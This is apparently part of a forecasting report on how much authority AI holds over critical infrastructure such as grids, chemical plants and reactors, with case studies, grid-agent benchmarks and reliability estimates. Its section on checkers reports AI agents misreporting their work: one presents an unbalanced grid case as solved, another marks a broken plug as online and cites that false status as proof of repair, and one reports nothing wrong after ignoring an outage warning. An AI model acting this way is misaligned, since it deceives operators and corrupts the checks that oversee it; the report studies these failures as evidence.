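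Documented cases can replace two of these assumptions. The Yorktown figures give $58,000 per position. For the outage, the committee described an eight-hour blackout on May 14, 1996, that affected 290,000 customers in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. An incorrect circuit breaker setting at a single substation caused it. An economist, Michael Conte, estimated that businesses in the region lost up to $30.8 million. The Yorktown and blackout figures are a year apart, so they don't need adjusting for inflation.

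| Input | Illustration | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| People per desk | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Yearly cost per person | $150,000 | $58,000 |
| Yearly saving | $730,000 | $284,000 |
| Cost of one outage | $10 million | $30.8 million |
| Rise in yearly outage probability that cancels the saving | 7.3 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |

With the documented figures, one additional blackout of this kind every 108 years would cancel the saving. This result is rough. It uses the cost of a sailor's position in place of a grid operator's, and if each position cost twice as much, the threshold would double to 1.8 points. Conte's figure was an upper estimate, but it covered only businesses.

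The assumed $10,000 per megawatt-hour looks reasonable compared with the real blackout. The average US customer, counting homes and businesses together, uses about 3 kilowatts. If all 290,000 customers lost power for eight hours, they went without about 7,000 megawatt-hours, at a cost of about $4,400 per megawatt-hour. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so that is nearly $9,000 today. The real blackout cost more than the hypothetical one mainly because it lasted longer.

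Both versions leave out the cost of the AI and assume that the utility no longer staffs the desk. A utility that keeps an operator on standby, as air traffic planners expected to do, saves much less. If one person supervised three AI-run desks, the utility would save two-thirds of the wages, or about $490,000 a year per desk. An $8 million installation for one desk would then take more than 16 years to pay for itself, about the same payback period as the Yorktown's.

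Agents could also prevent losses, since people were responsible for the wrong breaker setting in 1996. An agent that caught such errors and lowered the yearly risk by two percentage points would avoid $616,000 a year in losses at the documented figures, more than twice the wages. Software that saved labor but was even slightly less reliable than operators would be a net loss for society. The economic case for AI control therefore depends mainly on whether agents make fewer serious mistakes than operators, and much less on what operators earn.

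### Who keeps the savings and who bears the loss

The utility making the decision may weigh the trade-off differently, because it saves the wages while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. In the illustration, customers lose $10 million, but the utility loses only $150,000 in sales if it would have sold the missing electricity for $150 per megawatt-hour. It would need nearly five additional outages a year before its lost sales matched the $730,000 it saved. Repairs, fines and political backlash add to its costs, and liability law can make it bear more of its customers' losses.

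Regulation weakens a utility's incentive to save money by using AI. State commissions in the United States decide which costs a regulated utility may pass on to its customers. The utility generally recovers its approved running costs and earns a return on its investment in equipment. If it cuts $730,000 in wages, it keeps the savings only until the commission next resets its prices, after which customers benefit. Its managers may also expect more blame for one AI-caused blackout than praise for years of slightly lower bills. Because a new control center counts as an investment, they have a stronger incentive to buy AI as part of one than as a monthly subscription.

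A competitive firm, such as an independent owner of power plants or batteries, keeps the savings from cutting costs until its rivals make the same cuts. It also loses revenue whenever its own plant stops, so it has good reason to care whether an agent can run that plant reliably, but less reason to care about harm to the wider grid. In a 1996 survey of the power industry that the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee cited, 40% of respondents said that internal priorities in a competitive environment were the greatest obstacle to information security. The committee added that responsibility for reliability in the restructured industry was, for the moment, "largely theoretical".

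Cooperatives and town utilities belong to the people they serve, so the same group gets the savings and suffers the outages. Their size may matter more than their ownership. A desk staffed around the clock costs $730,000 a year, which is 73 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers and $73 per customer for one with 10,000. A blackout in a small town is also much cheaper than one in a city. If the whole town uses 20 megawatts, a one-hour outage costs $200,000 at the assumed rate, so 3.65 additional outages a year would cancel the savings from removing the desk.

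Many small utilities probably have no night staff to replace and rely on someone on call at home. For them, an agent would add supervision at hours when nobody is watching, so its mistakes would be compared with what goes wrong when the system is unattended. On cost alone, small utilities and competitive battery or generating companies are more likely than large regulated grid companies to be the first to grant level 4 or 5 authority.

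## Establishing how much authority AI has in 2026

By December 2026, AI software was adjusting valves and cooling equipment at several large industrial sites without a person approving each change. In the best-documented cases, the software was a learned controller built for a single process. General AI models were used in many more offices and control rooms but had less authority. They forecast demand, drafted documents and advised dispatchers, and in none of the accounts below did a general model clearly have authority above level 3 on the authority scale.

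Nearly all of the evidence comes from companies and agencies describing their own projects. They have reason to overstate the benefits, so their savings figures may be too high. The same motive makes their statements about authority more informative, because a utility that wants to look advanced will usually mention it if its AI runs equipment unaided. If a press release describes only advice, the AI probably only advises. The exception is a utility that has reason not to disclose its AI's authority, for example because its regulator or union might object.

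### From advice to action in Google's data centers

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves, which is level 2. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that, by August 2018, was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

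Every five minutes, the newer system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then picks the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits. The data center's local control system checks the settings again before applying them.

The operators prompted this change. They had learned some useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. As in the earlier argument about AI that only advises, human approval required ongoing work, and here the people doing that work asked to be relieved of it. Google does not appear to have promised that the system would only ever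 advise, so the change did not break a promise.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the remaining actions against limits that the operators set, and the local control system checks them against its own. The system monitors itself for violations and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site. If it breaks a limit, it switches to a neutral state, and it makes the handover gradual so that the equipment doesn't change abruptly. Ordinary automation rules serve as a backup, and a person can override the AI at any time.

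Google also narrowed the range of settings the AI could choose from, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen it later. The system's authority level rose while its scope shrank. A forecaster who records only the level would miss both the narrowing and any later widening, because neither changes the level.

Compared with the period before AI control, direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish a cause, and Google published no comparison with similar sites that kept the old controls.

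The system belongs at level 4 because it acts without approval, while operators supervise it and can switch it off. Supervising it may be harder than this suggests, because operators have to decide whether an unfamiliar action is clever or a mistake, possibly before they see the results. For example, Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed to see the AI use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy.

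Servers overheat without cooling, so cooling equipment would meet the main question's requirement that the equipment help deliver the operator's service. The case still doesn't count, because Google built the networks only for cooling.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reported that a learned controller ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days in a row, from January 17 to February 21, 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separated liquids with similar boiling points, and rain or snow could upset the process. Experienced operators had set the valves by hand because conventional automatic controls couldn't cope with these conditions.

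The controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. Yokogawa trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design information. The two companies then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it would have handled earlier problems. Next they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They let it control the valves only after these checks. The plant's existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place, and the companies had a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

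The live-data stage amounted to a short period at level 2, and the trial was at level 4. People only monitored the trial, and Yokogawa said that "basically, no human intervention was required", though "basically" could mean that people made occasional corrections.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total. On March 30, 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, had agreed to formally adopt the controller. Yokogawa reported that the controller stayed stable as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant. It also reported 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. A footnote limits this to the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must have been smaller.

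An ENEOS Materials executive mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's difficulties, which fits the earlier point that a shortage of operators favors AI. Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in use at the plant in Yokkaichi, where it has become ordinary equipment.

Yokogawa began selling a version of the controller a month before it announced the formal adoption. It also sells AI that suggests target values to operators, which is level 2, and AI that enters those values into an ordinary controller, which would be level 4 or above if nobody had to approve them. A customer can therefore start with advice and later buy AI with more authority from the same vendor.

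### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had installed several of these controllers at the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where they run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase rollout that ended with autonomous control of the unit's core process. Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, tested them, and then connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

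*Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10% to 15% in steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in electricity. These savings are well below the 40% in Japan, which is unsurprising because the Japanese figure covered one use of steam in a process that people had been running by hand.

The companies call the Fadhili controllers "autonomous control AI agents", which could easily mislead a forecaster. In reinforcement learning, an agent is any program that learns to choose actions, and these agents can't read a maintenance record or follow a written instruction. The headline "AI agents run a Saudi gas plant" would be accurate, but it wouldn't justify answering "yes" to the main question, which is about general AI models.

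### How long each step took

| Step | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: advice to direct control | 2016 | About September 2017 | Under 2 years |
| Yokogawa: start of project to live control | August 2020 | January 2022 | 17 months |
| Yokogawa: live trial to formal adoption | January 2022 | March 2023 | 14 months |
| Yokogawa: formal adoption to announcement at a major gas plant | March 2023 | October 2025 | 31 months |

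The first end date is approximate because it comes from a graph of the system's performance that begins in September 2017, almost a year before Google's announcement. Forecasters who rely on announcements may likewise learn about a general model's first level 4 authority many months late.

These delays are probably shorter than normal, because companies publicize the projects that worked and not the controllers that never got past the simulator. Google was also in an unusually easy position, because it owned the equipment and the AI, kept the savings and apparently needed no regulator's permission. Yokogawa's algorithm dates from 2018 and took about four years to get from a laboratory to a working column, including experiments on a set of three water tanks and a simulated plant.

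A utility could take a general AI model through the same stages, but setting the limits would take more work. An engineer can specify a safe range for each of a column's few valves, but an agent with a dispatcher's login can access everything the dispatcher can, and a sequence of individually permitted commands may still be dangerous. However, a general model doesn't need a new simulator and training run for every process, which could make deployment at the second and third sites much faster than it was for Yokogawa.

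### State Grid's Guangming model

The widest reported deployment of a general AI model in electricity is in China. State Grid, which supplies most of the country, has built Guangming, a model with about a trillion parameters that handles several kinds of data. CRI's *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025), an article from the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in July 2025 that the model was in use at the company's headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries.

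State Grid trained Guangming for the power industry but plans more than 600 uses for it across six areas of business, so it fits the definition of a general AI model. The six areas are grid operation, planning and construction, asset management, work control, customer service and business management. A subsidiary could use the model every day to answer customers' questions without giving it any control over breakers, so the number 27 measures how widely the model has spread, not how much authority it has.

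A project in Shanghai comes closer to live control. The city's power company used Guangming to build a system for virtual power plants, which are groups of batteries, air conditioners and other devices that a company coordinates as if they were one generator. According to CRI, the system can forecast the state of the grid, update trading strategies and control customers' devices within seconds. No person could approve each command that quickly, so some software must be sending commands without human review.

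It is unclear whether that software is Guangming, because the article attributes all of these abilities to the system as a whole. If Guangming, without needing human approval, chose which devices to turn down or set the targets that an ordinary controller then followed, State Grid Shanghai would meet the conditions of the main question. Guangming could instead supply the forecasts while a conventional optimizer selects the devices. This seems more likely, because a trillion-parameter model is a slow and expensive way to choose settings for thousands of devices every few seconds.

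The Shanghai case is the most important one to clear up in electricity. A technical paper or official description showing who or what picks the devices could change the answer for the whole sector, even if nothing in Shanghai had changed since 2025.

### The virtual chief dispatcher in Jiaxing

State Grid's subsidiary in Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, has developed a system called Qihang, which China Daily describes as a "virtual chief dispatcher". The system has less authority than that title suggests. It detects unusual readings and alerts the human dispatcher, makes telephone calls with an AI voice, sends out work orders automatically and prepares a ticket when the dispatcher clicks a button.

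Typhoon Co-may came ashore in Zhejiang at about 4:30 a.m. on July 30, 2025. At 8:19 a.m., Cai Yunjie, the dispatcher on duty in Jiaxing, handled a tripping fault while Qihang gathered information and sped up the paperwork. Such faults are hard to handle in a storm because the dispatcher has to combine fault data with the responses of protection and automation devices, often in a hurry.

That makes Qihang a confirmed case of level 2. It has probably also reached level 3, because the ticket is most likely a switching order that waits for the dispatcher's approval. The automatic work orders don't raise the level further, because they go to repair crews, not to equipment. China Daily doesn't specify what kind of model Qihang uses. The voice calls and written tickets suggest a language model, but simpler speech software and templates could do much of this.

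The company tested the arrangement in Pinghu, a smaller city that Jiaxing administers. A dispatcher, Gong Liwu, said it cut the time needed to find information by 30% and raised the efficiency of handling critical operations by more than 40%. The article doesn't define efficiency or describe how it was measured. The company is now extending Qihang to its other county-level subsidiaries.

Jiaxing's dispatchers are roughly where Google's operators were in 2016: they have a system that helps, but they still do the final step themselves. If that step becomes the slowest part of handling a fault, they may ask to have the system do it, as Google's operators did. But a mistaken switching order can black out a neighborhood or injure a repair worker, so their managers have stronger reasons to refuse than Google's did.

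### China Southern's planning agent

China's other large grid company, China Southern Power Grid (2026), presented its own models at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. MegaWatt Multimodal 2.0 is a general model for the power industry, and MegaWatt Yunrui is an agent that plans local distribution networks. In a live demonstration, Yunrui took ten minutes to write a planning report that included a risk assessment and recommendations for the grid's layout.

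Planning is level 1 work because engineers can spend weeks reviewing a proposed layout before anyone builds it, and the agent sends no commands to running equipment. The ten-minute figure is how long the report took to write, and it doesn't show whether an engineer would accept the report.

PowerAtomOS, China Southern Power Grid's operating system for its connected devices, may matter more to a forecaster. The company says the system is designed to connect and manage hundreds of millions of devices centrally, and describes a design that runs from computing centers through AI models and agents to equipment in the field. It doesn't claim that its agents command that equipment. But if it completes this design, it will already have a network route to the equipment, as the Ukrainian distributors did before the 2015 attack. Giving an agent authority would then mostly require changing its permissions.

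### What American utilities can reconstruct

US utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive. Both uses are level 1 if the AI works from exported data and level 2 if it advises operators live. Wilden reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are limiting wider use.

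One expert told Wilden that, at most utilities, nobody could work out afterward what information an AI system had used, what it did or why. This is one person's judgment, and "most" is not based on a survey of utilities.

If the expert is right, the missing records could move a forecast earlier or later. A utility that can't find out why an AI made a mistake has a good reason not to give it control, and would have trouble defending itself after an accident. Missing records also make unauthorized control harder to notice. If an agent with too many permissions changed a setting, the utility might be unable to tell whether the agent or an employee had done it. The lack of records may not last long, because recording what an agent reads and does is a fairly ordinary software feature that a vendor could add in an update.

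### The reactor with under 5% human intervention

In December 2025, reports appeared that the US government wanted AI to run nuclear plants with less than 5% human intervention. The figure comes from a single slide that Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, showed on December 3 at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that the slide gave an estimate of less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations".

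The estimate has no stated unit. It could mean that people take fewer than 5 of every 100 control actions, or that someone is at the controls for less than 5% of the day (72 minutes). A reactor running steadily at full power might nearly meet the second threshold with its existing automation. The phrase "normal operations" also excludes emergencies, when people would presumably intervene more.

Bahran's spoken description was more modest. The software would interpret plant data, detect small deviations early and "recommend preemptive actions", which is level 2. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded mainly to the slide, which she saw as showing a concerted effort to move away from human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people would lose the knowledge they need to step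 in.

404 Media doesn't connect the slide to a particular project, but the most likely candidate is Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads. A month after the symposium, the laboratory's director told Congress that Prometheus would demonstrate a reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention" (Wagner (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*). Bahran later praised the project publicly when the laboratory announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia.

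Elsewhere in the same testimony, Wagner was much more cautious. He said that AI would continuously adjust a reactor's operating parameters within safety limits, but that licensed operators would keep ultimate responsibility for safety. The two statements are compatible if Prometheus is aiming for level 4, but not if it is aiming for a reactor that nobody supervises.

### What the government agreed to fund

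Prometheus is part of the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department launched in November 2025 to speed up science and engineering with AI. The program's documents from 2026 consistently describe people staying involved. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that the department wants to use "human-in-the-loop" AI to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, May 2026) lists automating monitoring, diagnostics and control among the goals, along with lower staffing and continued human oversight.

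On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy awarded Prometheus $60 million over three years, if Congress provides the money. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that this was the largest award among the 278 projects selected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) repeats the human-in-the-loop condition.

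Two of the laboratories in the project describe the AI's authority differently. On its *Prometheus* page, Idaho National Laboratory describes operations software that monitors the plant, detects anomalies and recommends actions, which is level 2. Argonne National Laboratory expects AI agents to "manage routine plant tasks" and alert people when a complex decision is needed. That would be level 4 or 5 for the routine tasks, depending on whether anyone is watching. Neither laboratory repeats the 5% figure on its page. Argonne aims to halve the number of operating staff, which is a much smaller change than removing 95% of human intervention.

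Nothing in the project controls a working power plant yet. Its results so far include faster engineering analysis and AI control of a simulated small reactor. Idaho National Laboratory plans to finish the production version of the software by March 2027. The lab will offer it by subscription and through Amazon's and Microsoft's online marketplaces, and utilities will be able to install it behind their own firewalls. Each owner could then decide, within the regulator's rules, how closely to connect the operations software to its plant.

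A very small reactor is the most likely place for a first live test. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grand Challenges* calls near-autonomous, remote operation of advanced microreactors an essential economic milestone for the nuclear industry, presumably because a tiny reactor sells too little electricity to pay for a full control room. The laboratory is developing one such reactor, MARVEL, partly to explore autonomous control. Power Magazine expects it to connect to the laboratory's small grid by late 2027 or early 2028.

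### A research reactor controlled from another state

AI has already moved a control rod in a real reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes an experiment with PUR1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The researchers first adjusted its power remotely with an ordinary automatic control loop. They then added a reinforcement learning model that worked out the adjustments, and no one on site moved the rod by hand. The loop included computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

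A learned controller demonstrated level 4 at PUR1 while researchers watched, and the reactor's own safety systems could overrule every instruction it gave. Even if the controller had been a general model, the demonstration wouldn't have settled the main question, because it was an experiment on a research reactor.

The experiment still shows one way to connect a reactor to an outside network. After the malware infection at Kudankulam, officials reassured the public by saying that the plant's control system had no link to any outside network. The PUR1 team deliberately built such a link across three states and relied on the safety systems to make it acceptable. The FAA took a similar approach to the 787, allowing a connection on condition that it could do no harm.

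### Air traffic control

In early November 2026, the FAA announced that it would expand SMART, its air traffic planning system, across the country. On November 13, a network problem led the agency to stop flights nationwide, and the timing made people suspect AI. Smith (2026) points out in the blog post *AI Is the Punching Bag. Accountability Is the Point* that timing doesn't establish a cause. The FAA preliminarily attributed the problem to excessive network traffic that had destabilized its telecommunications equipment.

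A planning system is at level 1 or 2 as long as controllers make the decisions and instruct pilots, whatever kind of model the system uses. The FAA's 1981 plan also started with software that helped controllers plan, but it never reached its later stages. SMART's expansion is therefore weak evidence that the FAA will soon automate the controllers' decisions.

### Telecoms, cloud operations and water

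It remains unclear how much authority general AI models have in telecoms, cloud operations and water treatment. IBM's survey of telecoms executives doesn't settle the question for telecoms, because some of the networks they rated at the industry's Level 4 may already let a general AI model change live settings without approval, while others may rely entirely on fixed rules and narrow models.

Cloud companies can often let an agent restart or reconfigure their own servers without asking a regulator or telling the public. They also employ many of the people best able to build such an agent. Water utilities have less expertise, but there are many of them, and a contractor could install an agent at a small one without outsiders hearing about it for years.

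The table leaves the level for general models blank in these sectors because the evidence doesn't settle it. This gap matters for the forecast because communications was one of the most likely sectors for an early "yes". As of December 2026, the main question has no confirmed "yes" in electricity, nuclear power, oil and gas, or air traffic control. A forecaster should investigate telecoms and cloud operators before treating the worldwide answer as "no".

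| Sector | Highest confirmed level, general AI model | Highest confirmed level, learned controller | Date of evidence | Source | Level 4 by a general AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids | 2, probably 3 (Qihang, if it uses a general model) | Not rated | July 2025 | China Daily; CRI | None found; Shanghai's control of customer devices is unclear |
| Nuclear power | None on a live plant | 4, in an experiment on a research reactor | July 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory | None found |
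| Oil and gas | None confirmed | At least 4 (Fadhili) | October 2025 | Yokogawa | None found |
| Chemicals | Not rated | 4 (Yokkaichi) | January 2022; adopted March 2023 | Yokogawa | Open |
| Air traffic control | None confirmed; SMART is a planning system of unspecified type | Not rated | November 2026 | Smith | None found |
| Data center cooling | Not rated | 4 (Google) | August 2018 | Gamble and Gao | Open |
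| Telecoms networks | | Unclear from the industry's ratings | Undated survey | IBM | Open |
| Cloud operations | | Not rated | | | Open |
| Water treatment | | Not rated | | | Open |

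## Comparing AI reliability with what operation requires

The reliability a general AI model needs before it can run a pump or a breaker without approval depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Some mistakes do no harm, a checker or a protection system would stop others, and a human operator would have made some of them too. Researchers have tested language models on simulated grids and in a simulated home. They have measured performance on software projects much more thoroughly, but neither kind of evidence directly provides an error rate for a control room.

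### Tests on simulated equipment

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs a simulated network when a line is overloaded, a voltage is out of range or a section has lost its supply. A language model plans the repair from three kinds of action: operating switches, placing and using batteries, and cutting customers' load. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Google on three standard networks, the largest with 69 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). The hardest scenario had 29 of these problems at once. Four models resolved every case, and the two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took just under six seconds on average.

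The perfect scores are limited evidence that the models would be reliable in operation. The paper names seven scenarios, and success in all seven is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 35% in new ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models only with one another and left a comparison with conventional optimizers for later, so the results don't show that a language model improves on software utilities already own. The planner could also put a battery wherever one would help, which a dispatcher usually can't do in an emergency.

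*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower score on a harder test. The test gave an agent 39 cases in which losing a piece of equipment had pushed a simulated grid outside its limits. The agent fully repaired 17 of them and reduced total violations by 52.3%. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better.

In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) of Argonne National Laboratory connected six language models to a conventional power-system solver. On a 118-bus network, all six always found the cheapest acceptable generator settings, for which the solver provides a reference answer. The researchers then asked the models which five lines would cause the most trouble if they failed, a question with no reference answer. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini chose one different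 line and reported 165%.

Jin and colleagues leave open whether GPT-5 Mini analyzed the problem differently or found stress that the others had missed. If GPT-5 Mini was right, five other models, including one from a different company, agreed on a list that left out the worst case. A utility without an answer key therefore couldn't safely rely on a vote among models instead. Argonne National Laboratory's article on *GridMind* presents the system as a co-pilot that gives operators recommendations, which is level 2 on the authority scale.

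In *GAIA*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a power dispatch model of the same name by further training Meta's LLaMA2 on questions and answers drawn from simulations of generator adjustments, line disconnections and restarts after a total blackout. For example, they labeled a disconnection safe if a solver could still find a workable state for the grid afterward. GAIA therefore learned to predict what a solver would conclude, whereas the newer systems run the solver. It beat the original LLaMA2 on several measures in a benchmark of electricity questions, but this was a low bar because the original had no special training in dispatch.

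*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), the largest of these tests, put nine models in charge of a home's simulated devices during a power cut, using real home-automation software. The models were mostly small and did not include the strongest of late 2026. They had to charge an electric car before the outage, keep critical devices powered during it, and restore every device's earlier settings afterward. Each model faced 15 random variations of each combination of three warning lengths and two sets of instructions, for 810 runs in total.

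With the original instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fixed 96% of the faults after the outage, Qwen3.8-27B fixed 94%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 20%. The second set of instructions, which came from an automatic optimizer, raised the charge Qwen left in the car's battery from 20% to 28% but lowered the share of critical demand it met from 84% to 62%. A utility that tuned an agent to save energy might get a similar trade-off without noticing, unless it also measured the agent's performance on its other tasks. The study didn't compare the models with an ordinary script that saves each device's settings and restores them later, though such a script might have done the last part of the job about as well.

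### A model plans, a solver calculates, a checker decides

Most of the grid systems share a design that Rojas and colleagues set out as a general rule. The language model interprets the request, plans the work and explains the result. A conventional solver calculates every physical quantity. A checker then compares the solver's output with the equipment's limits, and only results that pass go to the operator. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which is separate from Argonne's similarly named system, uses a similar design to study the effects of connecting a new customer or generator to the grid.

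Grid-Agent shows the steps in more detail. Suppose a line is carrying 120% of its rated load. The system makes a copy of the network in software, and the model proposes closing a switch to reroute some of the power. The solver recalculates the flows on the copy. If the overload is gone and no new one has appeared, the checker approves the plan. If the plan made things worse, the checker restores the copy to its earlier state and the model tries again.

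This design handles invented numbers well. In an experiment on charging electric cars, Rojas and colleagues found that a model doing its own calculations left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that called an optimizer. The checker also rejects a plan that would overload another line, and the software usually rejects a badly formed command, so the agent can correct it. When the agent runs out of attempts, it is supposed to report failure instead of making up an answer. Reporting failure is much safer than sending a wrong command, but someone still has to deal with the overloaded line.

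The checker is only as reliable as its data. In a sample run from Jin and colleagues' paper, the solver reported success on a grid with 4,242 megawatts of load and only 3,868 megawatts of generation. A real grid must generate slightly more than its customers use, because the lines lose some power. The agent pointed out the gap of nearly 374 megawatts and suggested that the two totals might have been calculated using different assumptions. It still presented the case as solved, although the system is designed to reject results that don't balance.

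An agent can also corrupt the evidence the checker uses. In the smart-home tests, GPT-5 mini couldn't reconnect a television plug, so it published a message marking the plug as online and later cited that status as proof that the repair had worked. A checker reading the same record would have approved the repair. The checker therefore needs readings from a source the agent can't write to, much as a protective relay measures the current directly.

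Checking proposed actions also doesn't help when an agent fails to act. One small model took no action on a four-hour outage warning and reported that nothing was wrong. A solver also can't account for anything missing from its equations. For example, a power-flow calculation may show that reconnecting a line would relieve an overload, even while a repair crew is working on that line. The maintenance block in the SCADA software should stop that command, but only if someone has set it.

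Finally, an agent can undo any plan on a copy of the grid, but not every action on live equipment.

### From time horizons to a failure rate

None of these experiments had enough runs to measure rare failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides more general evidence. It gives agents software tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

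In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to convert a horizon into a failure rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. The 50% horizon is then the half-life, the added length that halves the chance of success. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that can't recover from mistakes must get every one right.

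A half-life of 27 hours implies a failure rate of ln 2 / 27, or about 0.026 per task-hour. The agent's chance of completing an eight-hour task is then e^(−0.026 × 8), or about 81%. The longest task it would complete 99.9% of the time is about 2.3 minutes. To reach 99.9% on eight-hour tasks, that length would have to grow about 205-fold, which takes 7.7 doublings, or 28 months at the present pace. If the doubling time returned to the seven months that METR reported in early 2025, the same growth would take 54 months.

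Each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes 3.3 doublings under this model. That was about two years of progress when Ord wrote the paper and is about one year now.

### Which curve to use

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the constant rate and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull distribution, to METR's data. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of success on a task of t hours becomes e^(−ln 2 × (t/27)^k). A constant rate corresponds to k = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6. Agents therefore do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

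METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic. The table shows the results of all three for a 27-hour horizon. The log-logistic results are based on an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

| Curve | Success on an 8-hour task | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Time until 99.9% on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 81% | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 28 months |
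| Log-logistic | 77% | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 30 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 72% | 1.4 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 50 months |

The curves nearly agree on eight-hour tasks, where there are data, but differ greatly at 99.9% reliability, where there are hardly any. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that horizons at 99% are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 99.9% estimates of 2.3 minutes and 1.8 seconds are therefore too uncertain to use in planning a control room.

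The 27-hour starting point is also uncertain, but this matters less. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer ones. The task set that METR (2026) introduced that January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the 28 months by about four.

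### Why a shift is not an eight-hour task

The time in these calculations measures how difficult tasks are. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. An agent that worked five times as fast as an operator would also make its mistakes five times as fast, if it had enough work to fill the time.

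An eight-hour shift is also not necessarily an eight-hour task. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose a shift consists of 40 separate jobs of 12 minutes each. With a constant failure rate, the chance of a shift without errors is still 81%. With the Weibull curve, it falls to 23% if the jobs are independent, because that curve gives agents a higher failure rate per minute on short tasks. Operators' work mostly comes in short pieces, so the short-task end of the curve matters most, and that end is uncertain.

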